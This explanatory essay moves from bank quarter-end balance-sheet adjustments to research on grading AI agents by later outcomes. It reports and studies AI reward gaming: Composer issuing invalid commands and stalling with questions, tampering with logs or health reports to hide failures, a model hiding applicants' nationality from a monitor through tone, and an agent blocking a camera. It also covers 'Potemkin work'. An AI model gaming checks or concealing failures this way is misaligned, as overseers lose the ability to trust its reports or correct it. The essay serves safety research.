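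The drop was even sharper in the market where dealers trade with one another. Liberty Street Economics reports that European banks' net lending there, the amount they lent beyond what they borrowed, fell from about $33 billion on a normal day to less than $0.25 billion at quarter-end. Their combined borrowing and lending fell by less than $20 billion, so withdrawing from the market explains only part of the drop. They also brought their borrowing and lending closer to balance, because the accounting rules let them cancel many of these trades against each other.

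Japanese banks also reported a single day's figures, yet their borrowing barely changed at quarter-end. Some banks therefore don't adjust their borrowing for a single-day check even when they have the opportunity. Differences other than the reporting rule could also explain part of the gap between European and US banks.

### When every day began to count

A change in UK rules gives a cleaner comparison, because the same banks worked under both systems. From January 2016, the seven largest UK-regulated banks had to meet the 3% minimum. For the first year, they could measure their balance-sheet assets on the last day of each month, but from January 2017 they had to measure them every day.

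Four of the 16 dealers in the market for repos on UK government bonds came under the new rule. *Repo Market Functioning* (Van Horen and Kotidis, 2018) plots the dealers' repo volumes from October 2016 to February 2017. The four had reduced their volumes at every month-end under the old rule, but these dips disappeared once the new rule counted every day. The other 12 dealers did not change their behaviour.

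The comparison with unaffected dealers makes it unlikely that a wider market change removed the dips. However, the plot includes only two month-ends under the new rule, and neither was a quarter-end, when banks in other countries shrink most.

In a blog version of the paper, Kotidis and van Horen (2018) report that the four dealers accepted 27% less repo business from clients on average after the change, while the unaffected dealers accepted 14% more. A dealer that could previously run a large balance sheet for most of the month and shrink it for the report now had to keep it smaller throughout.

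Most of the harm fell on small clients. If no other dealer had stepped in, they would have been able to place 32% less cash in this market, or about £2.9 billion. Foreign dealers made up part of the loss, and the unaffected dealers' share of business with small clients rose from 39% to 49%. Kotidis and van Horen warn that relying on foreign dealers could make the market less stable, because they may retreat to their home countries in a crisis.

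Whether this counts as a success depends on the ratio's purpose. It limits how much a bank can take on with a given amount of capital, and the daily average made that limit hold on ordinary days. The banks lost business partly because they now had to follow a rule they had previously been able to avoid for most of each month.

Daily averaging also suits banks better than job centres. A bank already keeps daily accounts, and another reporting period always follows, so its size never stops mattering. A job centre would have had to keep contacting former trainees, and even daily calls up to week 13 would have given it no reason to help them in week 14.

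### Quarter-end habits that remain

Daily averages haven't removed every quarter-end adjustment. Bostrom, Bowman and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens on Quarter-Ends in the Repo Market*, found that foreign banks' quarter-end cuts in borrowing had stayed stable over the previous three years. US dealers also changed their behaviour at quarter-end, even though their leverage ratio is based on daily averages.

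Some US and foreign dealers moved loans into central clearing, where a clearing house becomes the other party to every trade. Suppose a dealer borrows $5 billion from one client and lends it to another. Both trades normally add to its balance sheet. If both go through the same clearing house and end on the same day, the dealer can usually cancel one against the other and report neither, although the second client still gets its loan. By the latest quarter-ends in the data, centrally cleared lending was rising by more than $250 billion in the last few days of the quarter.

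A dealer whose leverage ratio is calculated as a daily average has no special reason to do this on the last day. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that different dealers are responding to different rules, and note that similar behaviour predates the leverage ratio and also appears at many month-ends. Some of the US dealers' trades may also be a response to the foreign banks' withdrawal, because the borrowers those banks turn away need another lender.

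## What happens when AI systems are graded on later outcomes?

In a few experiments, AI systems have improved when their reward depended on what happened after they finished. A shopping chatbot became more honest when its raters learned how a purchase turned out before they rated the advice. A coding model's edits stayed in the code slightly more often after its maker trained it on users' reactions. But the shopping outcomes were simulated, and most of the users' reactions came within an hour. Nobody seems to have published the most direct test of the deadline incentive, which would compare the work of agents told about a later check with the work of agents who expect none.

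### An adviser rated after the purchase

A person who rates a chatbot's advice right after the conversation has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that guess. In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show raters a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

In their main test, a shopper needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose among three products. The chatbot sees every product's features, while the shopper has to ask about them. Each training example takes four steps:

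1. The chatbot answers the shopper's questions. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, plays the shopper.
2. The simulated shopper buys one of the products or none.
3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens next, supplies the outcome, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution. Llama 3.1 70B plays this part too.
4. The simulated shopper compares two such encounters and picks the better one. An algorithm then adjusts the chatbot to give more advice of the preferred kind.

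With immediate feedback, the shopper makes the comparison without step 3.

The two methods reward different things. If U is the benefit that the shopper gets after the conversation, then

foresight value = expected U if the world is as the shopper believes

hindsight value = expected U if the world is as the world model predicts

A false claim that a television has 8K resolution raises the foresight value because the shopper believes it. The claim doesn't raise the hindsight value if the designers keep the chatbot's claims away from the world model, for example by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The world model can still make mistakes, but the chatbot can't exploit them by lying to the shopper.

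Liang and colleagues scored the true utility of each purchase separately. A product without the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, if the cheapest suitable television is $1,000 and the shopper spends $1,500, the score is 0.67.

When trained on immediate ratings, the chatbot, Llama 2 7B, learned to please shoppers and mislead them. Satisfaction rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. When the ratings were given with hindsight, both rose during training, satisfaction to 0.41 and utility to 0.18. Satisfaction may have been lower because the chatbot was more honest and sometimes had to report that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The world model didn't need to be especially good. When Llama 2 7B itself simulated the outcomes,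 utility still reached 0.12.

Liang and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people, who each shopped for a product that had to meet a set requirement. The buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement and chose whether to return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
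| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought, so immediate ratings could hardly tell the two apart.

The models were small and are now old, and the participants bought invented products. A more important limit is that nothing in the experiment worked at first and broke later. A television either had 8K resolution or lacked it on the day of the sale, so the simulated outcome revealed a fact that was already true, much as a held-out test reveals a missing case.

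The theory behind the method accounts for events the rater doesn't see. If the rater sees N steps of the outcome and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the unseen steps can account for at most a share γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference in value between two pieces of advice. With daily steps and a month of hindsight, that limit is less than 4% when γ is 0.9, but 73% when γ is 0.99. A firm that cares almost as much about next year as about this week therefore needs a long simulation, because a temporary fix can outlast a short one.

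### Rewards from people at work

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding-tool company Cursor trains its coding model on real outcomes, in the form of customers' behaviour. Cursor collects billions of tokens from customers' sessions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and adjusts the model. It then tests the new version for regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

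Cursor gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5, a predecessor of the model that Jain audited, and compared the results. After the training, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't report the underlying rates, the margins of error or how long an edit had to stay to count, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. A user may also keep a faulty edit because the fault hasn't shown yet.

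The model also learned to avoid being graded. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model learned to send invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

Composer learned to exploit another loophole by asking questions to put off risky edits. Part of the reward came from the model's edits, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad one loses 1 and a question earns 0. The model then does best to ask a question whenever its edit is less than 50% likely to be good, even if the request is clear. Composer's rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

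Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to discover in real use, because users who want to get something done complain, whereas a simulated test records a higher score. That seems right for faults that users notice. But both loopholes arose because the penalty did not cover some behaviour, and a check after a month could have the same weakness. If it graded only code that people had used, an agent would face no penalty for delivering a feature that nobody could find.

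Cursor's feedback also comes early. Most interactions are short, and users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit. In that hour, a user of the expense program might try "5 Mar to 9 Mar" and complain, but nobody would notice the hard-coded 2026. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

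### What a longer wait would cost

If Cursor waited 30 days for each reward, it could release up to 144 newer versions before the reward arrived. The reward would then be based on the work of a model that customers no longer used. Jackson and colleagues try to train only on data from the current version, because older data make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A developer could instead keep the model unchanged until the results arrived, but 50 rounds of training would then take more than four years.

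Producing rewards for coding agents takes a lot of resources even without waiting for later outcomes. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open language model, a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls per attempt, and the developers have to set up an isolated computer to test the result. The training run used only about 4,000 tasks and left about 10,000 others unused.

Later results also depend on events unrelated to the agent. In one open-source project where Rahman and colleagues tracked lines of code, later commits had modified 17% of the lines from supervised agents and 93% of the human lines. In another, they had modified 73% of the agent lines and 1% of the human lines. These are extreme cases, and one rests on only 30 agent lines, but they show how a reward for lasting code could depend more on the project than on the quality of the work.

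Rahman and colleagues could predict moderately well from the text of a change whether somebody would modify the code, but they did poorly at predicting when. They suggest that the timing depends on what happens in the organisation around the code. A check on a fixed date would therefore reward some agents and penalise others because the maintainers changed their plans.

### Which decision caused the loss?

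Even when a late result is reliable, the training algorithm must still determine which of many earlier actions caused it. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, study this problem with a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler. An agent orders stock each morning for 90 days. In some versions, restaurants order less in later weeks if they don't get their full delivery, so a saving today can reduce sales next month.

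The agent gets a single grade after the last day, based on the change in the value of the business. If the grade were based on ordinary profit, the agent could neglect customers in the final weeks without penalty. Bansal and colleagues therefore deduct an estimate of the sales that the business will lose over the next 28 days because customers have cut their orders. They also write off stock that would spoil before anyone bought it. The grade therefore includes some of the losses that come after the deadline. The grader can estimate these losses because the simulator's rules determine how customers react.

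Strong models often failed to connect a loss with its cause. Nine models played 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of those quarters, the agent wrote that its own short deliveries had reduced orders, and in just 12 it protected all six customers within three days. The models had not been trained on the simulator. Their failures suggest that grading later results would not be enough by itself, because an agent also has to recognise the consequence and act on it.

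Faster rewards weren't a good substitute for grading on later outcomes. When the researchers rewarded a model for managing the stock of single items, its daily scores rose but its profit over 90 days fell. Results for single items were a poor guide to total profit because the items share delivery fees and cash.

For their main training experiment, Bansal and colleagues replayed an old run up to a morning between day 60 and day 85, then had the open model Qwen3.8-27B continue from there four times. A continuation earned 1 point if it ended with more profit than the old run and 0 otherwise. All of them shared the same past and the same random events afterwards, so bad luck affected them equally. If R is a continuation's reward and R̄ the average of the four, the training weight is

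(R − R̄) / R̄

If one of four attempts succeeds, it gets a weight of 3 and each of the three failures gets −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. This happened at 8 of the 16 starting points.

The weight also applies to everything the model wrote over the remaining 5 to 30 mornings, so a sensible order on day 62 counts as a mistake if the model ruins the quarter on day 80. Only many repetitions can separate the sensible order from the later mistake.

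Rewards in dollars worked worse than a win-or-loss reward. A run that crashed counted as a loss of $65,000, which made the other continuations from the same morning look excellent, even when they did more than $3,000 worse than the old run. Over the same starting points, the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69% under the dollar reward, compared with 94% under the win-or-loss reward.

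On a business the researchers had kept for the final test, the model trained on late outcomes withdrew its protection of customers once per quarter on average, compared with 5.8 times for the untrained model. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in twelve to one. Average profit improved by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the improvement could be due to chance. The business still lost $4,495 a quarter.

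Researchers can also use a simulator to test a single decision by changing it and rerunning the rest. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol often noted that they should restock an item but didn't order it. When Bansal and colleagues replayed those episodes with the orders placed, the value of the quarter rose by between 1.3% and 2.7% of sales. A month of a real software project can't be rerun, so a developer who wants to know whether one edit caused an outage has to rebuild the conditions or rely on judgement.

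### Telling an agent about a later check

None of these experiments isolates the effect of expecting a later check. That would require giving agents the same task, announcing a later check to only some of them, and measuring whether their work lasted longer. No such experiment seems to exist for coding agents, although several have come close.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models work through chains of 20 requests on real projects without telling them that they were on a chain. On average, the models completed 51% of the chains. This rose to 59% when the models were told after each failed request that verification had failed and were allowed one repair. They were told only after handing in their work, so the improvement shows the value of learning about a mistake but doesn't measure the effect of expecting a check.

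Existing prompts also give agents little information about future work. In the standard prompt for *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski and colleagues tell the agent to solve the specification completely and add, "That is all you need to do." An agent that obeys has no reason to prepare for the next checkpoint. Patel and colleagues graded a second task in CodeThread, but the factor they varied was who had written the starting code.

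In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied what agents knew about later requirements. Twelve models attempted 61 software tasks, completing 40.3% when they received every requirement at the start and 51.6% when the requirements came in stages. Knowing every requirement in advance evidently didn't make up for having to meet them all at once. But the agents with staged requirements also had several sessions instead of one, and neither group was told about a later check of the finished code.

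Asking for better work has had mixed effects. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, concludes that stating quality requirements in the prompt helps less than expected. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) had agents check their own finished patches and fix any problems they found. This improved one measure but lowered the share of tasks solved for all three models, by 14.6 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

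Announcing a check might help less than hoped for the same reason. An agent can't repair a fault it doesn't recognise, even if its grade depends on it, and when Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether a finished implementation was correct, they were right only 53% of the time. But the o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues trained changed their behaviour according to what they believed the grader rewarded, so agents could plausibly respond to the date of a check too.

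Researchers could test this directly by telling one group of agents that a grader will run the tests once, at hand-in, and telling a second group that the grader will also have someone extend the code a month later and count the result toward the grade. Both groups would then get the same follow-up task. Both prompts should mention a check, because mentioning a benchmark made Claude Fable 5.2 cheat much less in peralice's test. A third group should get a plain request for maintainable code, since such requests made the code in *SlopCodeBench* tidier.

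If the agents who expected the later check wrote code that was easier to extend than the other two groups' code, lack of skill couldn't fully explain fragile work. If they didn't, the agents might be unable to do better or might be following habits that a prompt doesn't change. Training some copies of the model on the later result would help distinguish between these two explanations.

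## Could later checks teach an agent to hide failures for longer?

A later check rewards durable work only if the agent can't pass it by hiding the failure. When developers find a failure late and train against it, the agent may stop causing such failures or get better at concealing them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that an agent that learns to conceal them would have long-term aims its developers never intended. Nobody seems to have tested this with delayed checks on coding agents, but in simpler experiments, models have learned to corrupt an early step of a task so that a later step scores better. One training method removes that incentive, but it also limits what the agent can learn from later results.

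### How a short task could produce a long-term aim

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, distinguish AI systems with short-term goals from systems that plan long-term strategies. A short-term system delivers a product, such as a piece of software, that people can evaluate on its own merits. But nobody can judge a company's strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. They expect most of AI's power to come from short-term systems, which they think can't have a goal like taking over the world.

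Software fits this division less neatly than they suggest. Nobody who runs the expense program on the day of delivery will notice the hard-coded 2026, so a firm that wants durable software has a reason to check it again later. Christiano's argument, made in a comment on the essay, is about what happens when firms train on what they find.

Christiano's example is an AI that writes code for a business. The business could grade the code by reading it and asking the AI to explain its choices, or by running it and looking at resource use and users' reactions during the first hour. Running the code is more informative, so he expects businesses to feel pressure to do it. But grading code this way also rewards code that falsifies logs, destroys complaints or otherwise hides trouble for an hour.

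Some time later, the business discovers the tampering, perhaps by talking to users directly or noticing that customers haven't come back. It labels these cases as bad behaviour and trains the AI on them. Tampering then becomes rarer for one of two reasons:

- The AI has learned not to tamper.
- The AI has learned not to tamper in any way that the business would catch later.

In the second case, the AI has to consider what people will discover in a month, even though the business only wanted it to write some code. The business can repeat the process with every failure it finds, at longer and longer delays. Christiano fears that this eventually removes every failure that people can correct and leaves only those they can't.

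He compares this to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the general pattern behind them. The developers want an AI that does nothing bad, but they train it on whether anyone eventually noticed something bad, so it learns to avoid being noticed instead.

The same thing could happen even if developers never trained on the late discoveries. Christiano imagines that 5% of AI systems have long-term goals and 95% have short-term ones. If the 95% take every quick opportunity to tamper, developers will see them misbehave and end up choosing from the other 5%.

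The example leaves out systems that never tamper. Suppose that, of 100 systems, 75 tamper carelessly, 20 never tamper and 5 tamper only when nobody will catch them. A late check that eliminates the careless 75 reduces the number of systems that tamper from 80 to 5. But those 5 now make up a fifth of the remaining systems, up from a twentieth of the original 100, and the developers' records show no tampering. The check doesn't favour the honest systems over the careful ones, because both pass, so the mix that remains depends on how often training produces each kind.

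### Would the cover-up have to be perfect?

In replies collected on the forum LessWrong as *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, Edelman questions whether businesses would let this happen, since they would have to ignore the danger Christiano describes. They might do so if the AI hid its tampering almost perfectly, but Edelman thinks this would be hard even for an AI more capable than people, and that some of the damage would become visible and alarm people.

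He also expects much of the harm from a deceptive AI to fall on the businesses that use it, whereas nearly all of the climate damage from emissions falls on people other than the emitter. A deceptive AI would be more like a dishonest employee or a secret shortcut in an engineering project, and companies already take expensive steps to prevent those.

The web service example supports part of this. Suppose the patch is certain to fail before a check on day 30, but the agent can add a script that falsely tells the monitoring system the service is healthy. The patch and script together take 7 points of effort, compared with 10 for the durable repair. If passing earns 20 points, hiding the failure is the better choice only if it works more than 85% of the time. If passing earns 200, it has to work more than 98.5% of the time. A check that exposes even a small share of cover-ups can therefore make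 the durable repair the better choice.

But the chance that a cover-up succeeds can rise during training. The agent learns from each failed cover-up which methods to avoid, so the methods it keeps using will tend to be the ones that work.

Christiano agrees that tampering would almost certainly hurt profits, and that an AI wouldn't be very good at it without training. But a business could quickly train away any problem common enough to affect profits, and that training may teach the AI to hide its tampering. If there is a fairly easy technical solution, he thinks businesses may well adopt it. Otherwise, he expects strong pressure to train the visible problem away, with the least cautious organisations going first and others following because someone else would do it anyway.

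Another commenter doubts that leaks would cause much alarm. Companies could point to falling failure rates as progress and treat each remaining failure as a flaw in a technique that is still improving. People commit fraud all the time, but one famous case doesn't make everyone stop trusting each other.

Barak suggests keeping training separate from use, so that an AI has no interest in what happens to its code once a business runs it. Different AI systems would write and test the code, each with its own simple measure of success. Christiano likes the idea but points out that the testers could mislead people too. Training the testers on errors found later would recreate the same problem.

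Much of this disagreement is about how businesses will behave under competition, which is hard to test in advance. The central premise is easier to test. Christiano thinks researchers could probably measure whether training makes models refrain from tampering or only teaches them to pass the evaluations.

For example, a developer could train an agent on failures that appear within a week, then check again after a month without using the later results in training. If fewer failures also appeared between the first week and the end of the month, the agent would have learned something more general than how to make its work last a week. If failures merely moved to the second week, it would have learned only to delay them past the first check. To detect concealment, the later check would need evidence that the agent couldn't have falsified, such as customers' own records. Even then, the experiment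 couldn't rule out failures that both checks miss.

### A later grade is not the same as a longer plan

A fixed deadline makes an agent safer by giving it no reason to influence what happens afterwards. If the grade depends on a check on day 30, the agent has a reason to influence anything the grader will look at then, which it could do by keeping the service running or by falsifying the reports. Each later check therefore removes some of the protection that Cohen and colleagues wanted from a fixed end to the episode.

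However, an agent can earn a late reward without planning that far ahead. If durable repairs earn more reward over many training tasks, the agent may learn to look for the cause of a crash before restarting the service. This habit produces durable work even if the agent never considers what a grader will see in a month.

An agent can also plan further ahead than its grading requires. Language models learn a lot about long-term consequences from predicting text, so a model later trained only on short tasks may still be able to plan for next year. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a 2026 analysis of AI systems that aim to do well in training and evaluations, suggests that developers could redirect such a system just by describing a new reward, if it trusted them. Announcing a check next month could then make it plan further ahead without more training.

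According to the same analysis, these systems are likely to need few examples to adapt to a new reward. This weakens the reassuring argument that late results arrive too slowly to teach an agent much by trial and error. A model that already understands how people check software might need only a few late failures to learn what to hide.

The timing of a check matters, but so does the number of actions an agent can take before it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, defines an episode as a set of actions that share the same reward. An agent that hands in a patch and stops has taken the same few actions whether the grade comes that evening or a month later. An agent that runs the service all month for a single reward can take thousands of actions towards that reward, including many that change the evidence.

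A developer who wants to grade work later can therefore reduce the risk by ending the agent's access when it hands the work in. Some risk remains, because a script the agent left behind could still falsify reports.

### Grading each step by a forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to reward foresight without rewarding results. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts the action at step i to increase

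r_i + γ·r_{i+1} + γ²·r_{i+2} + …

where r_i is the reward for that step and γ sets the weight of later rewards. An early action therefore gets credit for what later actions earn. With MONA, training adjusts the action to increase only

r_i + A_i

where A_i is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later on. The overseer can be a person or another model and can spend a long time on research, but the forecast must not depend on what the action actually leads to.

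In the expense program, for example, an overseer who expects the firm to need German dates next month could reward the agent as soon as it chose to write a single shared date reader. The agent would learn to prepare for later requests because the overseer values preparation, even though it gets no reward for the later success.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the action it is taking now. The proof covers only incentives from training, so a model might follow a long-term scheme for some other reason.

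### Three experiments with short and long horizons

In the experiment closest to ordinary coding, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash turned a written request into ten tests and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The code's score depended on how many of Gemini's tests it passed.

Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very easy tests, such as a set that all had the same right answer. Trivial code could pass them, so the model earned a high reward but did badly on the researchers' held-out tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward but did better on the held-out tests. Both methods scored each step by the same rules, but with MONA the score for the code no longer influenced how the model learned to write tests. Barak had mentioned in his exchange with Christiano that an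 AI might write easy tests like these for its own future code.

Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer". They think this subtly affected what it learned.

The second experiment tested whether a model would get information past a monitor undetected. The model read a loan application, rewrote it without the applicant's nationality, and made a decision from the rewritten version alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The monitor lowered the reward for mentions of nationality.

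With ordinary training, the model made nearly perfect decisions without alerting the monitor. It conveyed the applicant's nationality through tone, describing the same finances more critically if the applicant was English than if they were Welsh. With MONA, the model was right about 70% of the time, as Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report in *MONA*, a blog post about the paper.

The experiment shows that a later reward can teach a model to get information past a monitor. It doesn't establish Christiano's claim that penalising what people catch teaches concealment, because the monitor's penalty may not have caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

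The third experiment varied the horizon directly. In a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points for every step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent should push in only one. But it can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

Farquhar and colleagues varied the agent's horizon, which is how many steps of future reward it took into account. With accurate forecasts, the agent delivered one box when the horizon was short but blocked the camera when it was longer. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but they still found horizons at which it succeeded without cheating.

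The agent in this experiment calculated the best behaviour for a tiny grid, and its horizon was a setting in the algorithm. The result shows how a longer horizon can make cheating worthwhile, but not how far ahead a language model would plan after training on later rewards. Researchers could measure that by training copies of one model on rewards with different delays, but no such experiment seems to exist. Bansal and colleagues trained a model on late business results, but didn't design their experiment to detect concealment.

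*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a neural-network version of the grid-world agent, using the original team's released data. After ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of attempts. After training with MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of attempts.

Heath then replaced the perfect forecasts with those of a trained classifier. The best of these agents never cheated either, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may not have had time to learn the task. For the same reason, the absence of cheating is only weak evidence that learned forecasts are safe.

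### What the forecasts miss

An overseer who doesn't look at results can't reward a good idea that nobody understands in advance. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move that the Go program AlphaGo made against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and recognised its brilliance only after the game.

The researchers therefore don't recommend MONA for current systems and would increase monitoring first. They suggest it for special cases where developers can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

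For coding agents, the more ordinary problem is that reviewers aren't very good at predicting which work will last, as the studies of merged code suggest. A later check can reveal flaws that reviewers miss, but MONA doesn't use the results of that check in the reward.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the coding experiment, the model sometimes wrote a long list of special cases, one for each test, though a penalty for long code made this a poor strategy. An agent that submits a whole program at once could do the same and earn full reward if the overseer didn't notice. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

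The protection can fail if the forecast depends on actual results. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers gave the rewritten application to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and based the approval on the result of the copy's decision. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because it could raise the approval by influencing the copy.

Farquhar and colleagues see this as a warning about hindsight simulation, the method Liang and colleagues used to make shopping advice more honest. The two results are compatible, because hindsight exposes a false claim about a television when the outcome contradicts it but doesn't help when the outcome looks good and the problem is how the agent achieved it.

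A forecast can mislead an overseer in a similar way if it predicts the wrong thing. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who consults a prediction market. Traders who spotted the hidden nationality would correctly bet on a high reward, and the overseer would unknowingly approve the trick. Likewise, a forecaster who knew the web service was sending false reports might correctly predict that it would pass the check on day 30. The overseer would do better to ask forecasters whether customers will be able to use the service.

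Past results could still inform the forecasts. A reviewer who knows that similar patches failed in their second week can mark down the next one, even if those earlier failures never changed an agent's grade. But the records have to be accurate, because if an agent had falsified reports to make failing services look healthy, the reviewer would learn to approve the same trick.

### Good work only where somebody might look

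An agent that cares only about its evaluations has reason to do good work where it expects a check, but little reason elsewhere. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research calls the result "Potemkin work", after the villages that were said to have impressive fronts and nothing behind them.

The author worries most about AI systems that do safety research, because it is hard to tell whether such research is good. Work that makes models more capable is easier to check with experiments and benchmarks, so sloppiness would probably hold it back less. Developers might then build more powerful systems while relying on safety work that only looked sound. The author accepts that an AI could also do poor work on hard-to-check tasks because it never learned to do them well or doesn't try very hard.

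Like Christiano, the author expects that repeatedly training away the misbehaviour developers notice will favour systems with longer-term and more ambitious aims. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes one possible end point, an AI that wants above all to keep its influence over how the system behaves. An AI that wants only reward is easier to catch. Developers could offer it control of its own reward on an isolated computer and tell it truthfully that this is a test. It would accept even if the developers then decided not to deploy it, whereas an AI that wanted to keep its influence would behave well.

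According to the analysis, long-term measurements could still be useful as rewards because they would let developers ask for qualities that no immediate test can measure. But an AI that responds to distant rewards may also respond to promises from outsiders, and gaming a long-term measurement could do more damage. The analysis therefore advises against making long-term measurements most of an AI's incentives.

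To avoid the wait, it suggests using a chain of short-term forecasts. For the web service, the agent's reward could be a forecast, made on day 2, of the result on day 30. Developers would score that forecast against one made on day 3, and so on until the real result arrived. If each forecast is right on average, the agent can receive a fair reward after one day. The incentive to hide failures would remain, though, because the forecasts would rise whenever the forecasters expected a trick to fool the final measurement.

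Training an AI on real work, as Cursor does, could lead it to plan even further ahead. If the reward reflects the success of a whole project, the AI may come to treat all its work on the project as one long task. It might then coordinate its actions to keep anyone from discovering its shortcuts.

*Fitness-Seekers* describes these predictions as speculative. It mentions MONA as a possible safeguard, because MONA favours an AI that cares only about the reward for a single action, and one action leaves little room for a scheme. The paper expresses little confidence in this safeguard, since the AI might still find ways to coordinate its separate actions.

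*Fitness-Seekers* also warns developers against using all their best checks for training, because they would then no longer be able to notice cheating. They could hold back a late check for this reason. If it revealed failures, they would have to choose between using the flawed system anyway, training against the warning signs, and falling behind their competitors.
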